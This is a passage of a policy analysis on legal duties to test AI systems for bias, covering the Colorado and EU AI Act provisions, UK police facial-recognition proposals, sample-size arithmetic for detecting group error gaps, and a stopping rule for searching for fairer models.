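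A lender that stops testing could therefore still face a claim from a borrower or a state. But interviewees said that federal examinations for disparate impact had kept lenders testing. Most of what examiners expected was never in the statute, so an administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. The interviews cannot show how many lenders have cut back since.

### Colorado's change of approach

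Colorado's 2024 law would have required organisations to assess the risk of discrimination when they deployed a high-risk AI system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial change. Liu notes that the law's replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the assessments and the duty to manage risks. From 1 January 2027, organisations will instead have to tell people about the use of AI, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review.

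The legislature postponed the start of the 2024 law from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect, so there is no evidence of what its assessments would have found.

Governor Jared Polis had signed the 2024 law despite worrying that it would burden technology companies and add to a patchwork of different state rules. He also objected that it regulated a system's results regardless of intent. Another argument for the new approach is practical: an assessment may sit unread in a company's files, while a notice reaches the person who has lost a job or a loan, and human review gives them a chance to correct a mistake.

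The case for keeping the assessments is that individuals cannot see a pattern across decisions. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and sends each rejected applicant an accurate explanation about their income or credit history. No recipient would learn from the explanation that the rates differed. Human review helps only those who ask for it. If one in 20 people with a mistaken rejection asked, even a perfect reviewer would leave 95% of the mistakes uncorrected.

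The 2024 law would not necessarily have exposed such a gap either, because it prescribed no statistic. An organisation could have discussed discrimination at length without measuring it. But the law did require somebody to look at the effect on groups. Notice and explanation are more useful to a person who already suspects something has gone wrong.

### The EU's assessments and monitoring

The EU's AI Act also requires a written assessment, and it adds monitoring. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city would probably have to write an assessment before using a model to help decide who receives benefits.

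The assessment has to describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation must send the result to the national regulator and update it when any of these details change. Article 27 sets no error rate, sample size or maximum gap, so an organisation could complete the form without testing for bias. Like Canada's questionnaire, it leaves the first judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system.

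Article 72 covers what happens afterwards and places the main duty on the supplier. The supplier must plan how to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This could reveal problems that a single customer would miss. If a face-search system produced two false matches of Black women in each of 20 police forces, a supplier that collected all the results would see 40.

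But the supplier depends on its customers for that information, and they may not record it by race or sex. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces. Liu points out that the article does not specify what should prompt a review, and that the product needs a new formal assessment only after a substantial change to the system itself. A change in the population would not count, even if it made the errors more unequal.

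The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not been tried yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Until the duties apply, a public body can introduce a high-risk system without the assessment in Article 27, although data protection law and the ban on discrimination still apply.

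## What a stronger testing duty would have to specify

Britain has no law requiring police forces or government departments to run bias tests, but two proposals from autumn 2026 could lead to one. The government wants independent testing of police technology, and a committee of MPs and peers wants a broader law on AI. Both proposals leave most of the details to later legislation or codes of practice, and those details will largely determine whether the tests detect bias.

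### The government's plan for police technology

According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), any technology the police use will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. Ministers also plan a specific law on facial recognition, a code of practice and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology.

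Algorithms funded by the Home Office must already have an independent bias test, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The new requirement would also cover software that police forces pay for themselves.

But the announcement names only age, gender and race, and the equality duty covers more characteristics. A system could pass a test for all three and still fail more often for people with facial disfigurements or for women who wear headscarves.

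The plan may also miss other kinds of AI. The Home Office intends the framework to cover biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" when law enforcement and other public bodies use them. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked for it to cover any tool that profiles people for law enforcement, and to apply to DWP among other bodies. A welfare fraud model uses no biometrics, so the government's wording would probably exclude it.

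The new watchdog would absorb the role of William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. He welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a technology works well enough, how national standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers may come in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not introduced when he wrote in mid-November. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, and *New inquiry* (2026) noted concerns about bias in facial recognition.

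### The committee's call for an AI Bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks. The committee heard, for example, about tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

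In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee notes that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. It wants a bill that would:

- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- make developers, suppliers and users each carry out checks suited to their role;
- require organisations to disclose when and how they use systems that significantly affect people;
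- create a single AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing.

The committee also says that a person's mere presence in the process is not meaningful human involvement. If Parliament wrote that into law, DWP and the police could no longer rely so heavily on the fact that staff make the final decision.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee prefers to put broad principles in the statute and details in codes of practice. Even if ministers accepted all 20 of its recommendations, someone would still have to choose an error measure and a sample size. Prior approval would have the same weakness as an assessment written before launch, unless the approval lapsed when the system changed.

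*Written evidence (RAI0087)*, a submission to the inquiry, proposes compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof. Reversing the burden would give organisations a strong reason to test their systems, because they would struggle to defend a system they knew little about.

The government was due to respond by 14 November but had not published a response when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) appeared on 1 December. In a September letter to another committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

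### Which errors to count, and at what setting

According to techUK, the Home Office's consultation on the police framework cited tests that found no statistically significant differences "at current police settings". A statute would have to address both the settings and statistical significance, because police can change the settings, and whether a difference is significant depends partly on how many people the testers included.

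The right measure depends on what a mistake does to people:

| Use | Harm to the person | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Police stop an innocent passer-by | False alerts ÷ people scanned who are not on the watchlist |
| Search of stored photographs | An innocent person becomes a suspect | False positive identification rate |
| Fraud model | An honest claimant waits longer for money | False positive rate |
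| Job shortlisting | A suitable applicant misses an interview | Share of suitable applicants the system rejects |

Detection rates matter too, especially when a system looks for missing people or decides who gets help. A code could set a limit on the main measure and require the body to publish the others.

Any approval should name the software version, the threshold and the maximum size of the watchlist or database. Otherwise a police force could pass a test at a high threshold and then lower it to get more results, as police chiefs did on the national database in 2024. If a force wants to vary the threshold, the testers can cover the whole range with little extra work, because they can usually apply several thresholds to the same scores.

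The government does not always say which setting its claims about bias apply to. In December 2025 it said that the replacement algorithm for the national database could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. In November 2026 the Home Office described a new algorithm for retrospective searches, available to police forces from 2027, as "highly accurate and without bias", and gave no setting. No test can show that an algorithm is unbiased at every threshold and on every kind of picture.

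### How many people a test needs

Suppose the true false positive rates are *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For rates of 1% and 2%, the part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196, or 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² gives 295, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300.

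| True false positive rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---:|
| 1% and 10% | About 100 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 |

In each of the last three rows, one group is twice as likely as the other to be wrongly flagged, but the test needs ten times as many people each time these mistakes become ten times rarer. The test must count only people the system should not flag, such as honest claimants or people who are not on the watchlist.

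False alerts from police cameras are so rare that no force could hire enough volunteers to compare the rates between groups directly. Testers can produce more errors by running the volunteers' faces against a much larger watchlist than the police use, or by lowering the threshold. The results show which groups would probably face more errors in normal use, though the gap between groups may differ at the stricter setting.

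Repeating the test on the same people helps less than it seems to. If 100 volunteers each walk past a camera ten times, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the 1,000 walks provide about as much information as single walks by 270 people. This is because someone who resembles a face on the watchlist tends to set off the alarm repeatedly.

#### Why "no significant difference" is a poor pass mark

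A body that only has to show no significant difference has a reason to run a small test. With 100 people per group and true rates of 1% and 2%, the test would miss the difference more than 90% of the time, and the system would pass.

The code could instead require the body to show that any gap is smaller than a stated limit. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and the true rate is 1% in both groups. The body would need to test about 1,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that one specified group's rate is no more than a point above the other's. A test on 100 people would almost certainly fail to show this, so the body would have to collect more data.

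### Small groups and combined characteristics

If a group makes up 2% of claimants, an office would have to test 115,000 randomly chosen people to include 2,300 from that group. A large comparison group reduces the number needed from the small group somewhat, but even if the office knew the majority's false positive rate was exactly 1%, it would need about 1,200 people from the small group to detect a rate of 2%.

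Testing combinations of characteristics requires even more people. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, which would take 69,000 people at 2,300 each. Testers would also compare 29 of those groups with a reference group. Even if the system treated everyone equally, there would be a 77% chance of at least one statistically significant difference, assuming the comparisons were independent. A standard correction for this roughly doubles the number of people needed.

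A stronger testing duty should cover combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex, because the national face search had its worst results for Black women, while its false positive rate for Black men was low.

A cheaper method is to test in stages. With about 100 people in each of the 30 groups, or 3,000 in total, testers would have a reasonable chance of finding a tenfold gap of the kind in the table above. They could then recruit more people from the groups with the worst results and repeat the test on those groups alone. This would catch the largest disparities but might miss a group whose false positive rate is only double.

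Some groups are too small or too varied for a single error rate to be informative. Disabled people include wheelchair users, blind people and people with facial paralysis, so an average across all of them could hide a serious failure for one of these groups. Watching 20 people with facial paralysis use the system and finding out why it fails may be more useful than calculating an error rate for disabled people as a whole.

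### Getting data on race and disability

Public bodies often lack the data they need to compare groups. DWP lacked data on ethnicity, and police forces lack data on the people who pass their cameras.

UK data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use it to monitor equality between groups. This permission does not cover decisions about a particular person or uses likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and people can object in writing to the use of their data. Data on sex and age does not have this special protection. Stricter conditions apply when the police handle sensitive data for law enforcement.

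The EU's AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised or artificial records, would not work. Suppliers must limit access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI, and to systems that are not high-risk.

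Deleting the data protects privacy but makes it harder to check whether a bias has returned. Amsterdam's welfare model developed new gaps after the city corrected the old ones, so a single test would not have been enough. A body could keep the totals for each group and collect a fresh sample for the next test.

These laws let organisations use the data, but they do not make anyone supply it. A testing duty could therefore include a choice of methods:

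- Volunteers can give their ethnicity and any disability for a laboratory or street test, so the body need not collect this from the public.
- The body can survey a random sample of the people it has dealt with and send reminders to those who do not reply.
- A statistics office can match the body's records to its own and return only totals, as in the Dutch student finance case.
- Staff can record the ethnicity they perceive, as South Wales officers do after a face scan.

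Staff can misjudge people's ethnicity, which tends to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 1% and 2%, and staff put 10% of each group in the other. The measured rates would be 1.1% and 1.9%, and the test would need about 3,600 people per group to detect the gap, instead of about 2,300. If staff misclassified 20%, it would need about 6,400.

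### When to test again

A yearly test is easy to write into law, but a system can change the day after it passes. A code could also require a new test when:

- the supplier changes the algorithm;
- the body changes the threshold, or its watchlist grows beyond the size in the approval;
- staff start using different cameras or poorer pictures;
- the body uses the system for a new purpose or on a different population;
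- the number of complaints or overturned decisions rises sharply in one group.

Testing every minor update in full would be wasteful. Suppliers could first run the old and new versions on the same set of test faces. If no group's scores change much, the earlier result can stand. If any group's scores do, the body should set a new threshold before it uses the update.

Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. If a body compares two groups every month at the 5% level and there is no real difference between them, it has about a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result within a year. Some statistical methods remain valid however often the body checks the data. They usually need more data than a single test would to detect a given difference, but they allow the body to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

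### Who tests and who pays

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. For bias testing, this suggests dividing the work between the supplier and the public body. The supplier can pay to test each version across many groups, since the results are useful to all its customers. The public body knows where it will put the cameras and whose pictures it will search, so it should test the system under those conditions.

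An independent laboratory should choose the test cases and calculate the results, even if the supplier pays. The public body would remain legally responsible, because the Court of Appeal held that public bodies cannot delegate the equality duty.

Critics of a testing duty can fairly object that small bodies cannot afford the tests. If a test costs £100 per participant and needs 2,300 people from each of four groups, the bill would be £920,000. That is far too much for one small police force, but split equally between the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales, it would be about £21,000 each.

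Councils could pool their results instead. If a council's fraud model scores 400 honest claimants a year, and 40 of them are from a particular minority, the council would need more than 57 years to collect results for 2,300 honest claimants from that minority. Sixty such councils using the same model could collect enough in one year. They would still have to watch for local differences, because pooling could hide a gap at one council, just as it could hide a gap at one company when New York employers pool their results.

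The law could also exempt low-risk uses. A council should not need thousands of volunteers before using software to sort its own invoices. But cost is a weak argument for using an untested system to stop benefit payments, even if the public body cannot afford any reasonable test.

### What to publish and what should force a stop

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants organisations to tell people when and how they use AI. This would help someone who suspects a mistake, but it would not show how a system's errors vary between groups, so a testing duty would have to require that information separately.

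The published result should include the version, the threshold and, for each group, the number of people tested, the number of errors and the range of likely error rates. Outsiders could then tell whether an error rate of zero came from testing 50 people or 50,000. Fraudsters would learn little from these figures, because error rates by group do not show which details the model uses. Bodies should publish every test, including those with poor results, by a fixed deadline. Otherwise another year could pass before the public learned of a problem like the one in the national face search.

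Parliament would also have to decide what happens after a bad test result. Under the government's plan, an injunction depends on a force breaking the rules. If the rules only require a test, a force could find a large gap, publish it and keep using the system.

A limit based only on the ratio between groups' error rates would be too strict when errors are extremely rare. A rate of three in a million is three times as high as one in a million, but it affects very few people. A limit based only on the difference between the rates would be too lenient for serious harms. A code could set a maximum error rate for every group and a maximum ratio between groups that applies once error rates pass a certain level.

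The duty would also have to allow for chance in test results. Suppose it sets a maximum false positive identification rate of 1%. If the whole range of likely rates for a group is above 1%, the body has to stop using the tested setting. If the whole range is below 1%, it can continue. If the range includes 1%, the body has to test more people by a deadline.

In the laboratory test of the national face search, the range for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 was about 5% to 15%, so the police would have had to stop using that threshold. At 0.85 and 0.9, the sample of 60 women was too small to show whether the police would have had to stop, so they would have needed a larger test.

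Stopping can also do harm, since the police may miss an offender or an office may pay a fraudulent claim. A body should therefore be able to raise the threshold or limit the system to better pictures instead, provided a test shows that this works.

A draft bill by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, would instead reward employers for testing. An employer facing a discrimination claim over AI could have a defence that depended partly on whether it had followed the EHRC's guidance on auditing the system before use, met technical standards and obtained a certificate from an approved body. This might persuade more employers to test than the distant threat of an injunction. But a certificate should stop counting once the system changes, or an employer could use an old audit to defend a newer version that discriminates.

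### When fairness measures conflict

Lawyers and engineers sometimes object that a statute cannot demand fairness because several measures of it are incompatible. These measures do conflict when fraud rates differ between groups. Suppose 5% of claimants in one group and 10% in another are fraudulent, and a model detects 40% of fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in both. Then 51% of its flags will be right in the first group and 69% in the second.

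But a law does not need to equalise every measure. For a fraud check, Parliament could reasonably limit the false positive rate, because honest claimants most need protection. The share of flags that are correct would still be worth publishing, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit because recorded fraud rates may reflect whom officials chose to investigate.

In laboratory tests of the national database's face search, a threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives but made detection rates unequal between racial groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group could even out either the false positive rate or the detection rate, but it would probably be direct discrimination. A better remedy is software that tells faces apart well in every group, which would reduce both gaps.

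### When bodies aim for the metric

Organisations can also meet a target without helping the people it is meant to protect. The benefits office that wrongly flagged 200 honest people in group A and 600 in group B could equalise the rates by flagging another 400 honest people in group A at random. Nobody in group B would be better off, and 400 more people would face an investigation. A maximum error rate for every group would prevent this if it were low enough.

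Suppliers might also adjust their software to do well on a familiar set of test faces. The laboratory can make this harder by keeping the faces secret and replacing some of them each year. Inspectors could also choose which days of live use to examine, so that a force could not set up its best cameras just for the inspection.

If the law leaves the metric open, a body can evade the duty by choosing whichever measure makes its system look best. A fixed core of measures that the regulator could add to would at least let people compare bodies. The regulator could change the measures in a code of practice without waiting for a new Act.

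### How long to look for a fairer model

A stronger duty might also require bodies to look for a less discriminatory version of their system. But a developer can always train one more model, and American lenders have complained that nobody can say when they have searched enough.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop. It relies on the fact that training usually involves chance, for example in the order in which the computer processes the examples. If developers repeat the training, they get models with similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. The procedure works roughly as follows:

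1. The developer sets the minimum accuracy a model needs and measures the gap between groups in each model that meets it.
2. Before starting, the developer divides the cost of training one more model by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The result, *γ*, is the smallest expected improvement that would justify another attempt.
3. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from the next one.
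4. When that limit falls below *γ*, the developer stops and uses the model with the smallest gap so far.

The limit in the third step is the product of two numbers. One is the most by which a better model could be expected to improve on the best so far, *u*. Since the gap cannot fall below zero, this is at most *u* itself. The other is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will be better at all. After *t* models (where *t* is at least 2), and with a probability *δ* of being wrong, it is:

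1 − [(*t* − 1) ÷ *δ* + 1]^(−1 ÷ (*t* − 1))

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of four percentage points in selection rates, and *δ* is 5%. After 100 models, the upper limit on the chance of a better one is 7.4%, so the expected improvement is at most 4 × 0.074, or about 0.3 points. If *γ* is 0.1 points, the developer has to continue, but can stop after about 350 models if the best gap stays at four points.

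On average, the chance that model 101 beats the previous 100 is about 1%. The formula gives a higher figure because it must hold whenever the developer stops, even after an unlucky run of poor models. If the developer can assume that very fair models are no more common than slightly less fair ones, the largest expected improvement falls from *u* to half of *u*, and about 160 models would be enough.

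Hays and colleagues tried the method on public datasets about lending, employment and mortgages. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. The formula usually cannot show this so early, because it assumes much less about the models than the researchers could see in their experiments.

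The stopping rule answers the complaint that a search would never end, but only for one training method. A developer who repeats a poor method 350 times can show that another repetition is unlikely to help, even though removing a variable or collecting better data might have halved the gap. A duty to search should therefore require developers to try a few different approaches and apply the stopping rule to each.

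Somebody also has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth. If the developer decides it is worth very little, *γ* becomes large and the search ends almost at once. A regulator could set *γ* for each type of decision, making it smaller for stopping someone's benefits than for choosing which adverts they see. The regulator would also need to check the minimum accuracy, because a developer could set it so high that only the original model passed.

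The best of 350 models will also tend to look fairer in the test than it is, because the developer chose it partly for a lucky result. Before the body uses that model, an independent tester should measure its gap again on people whose data was not used in the search.
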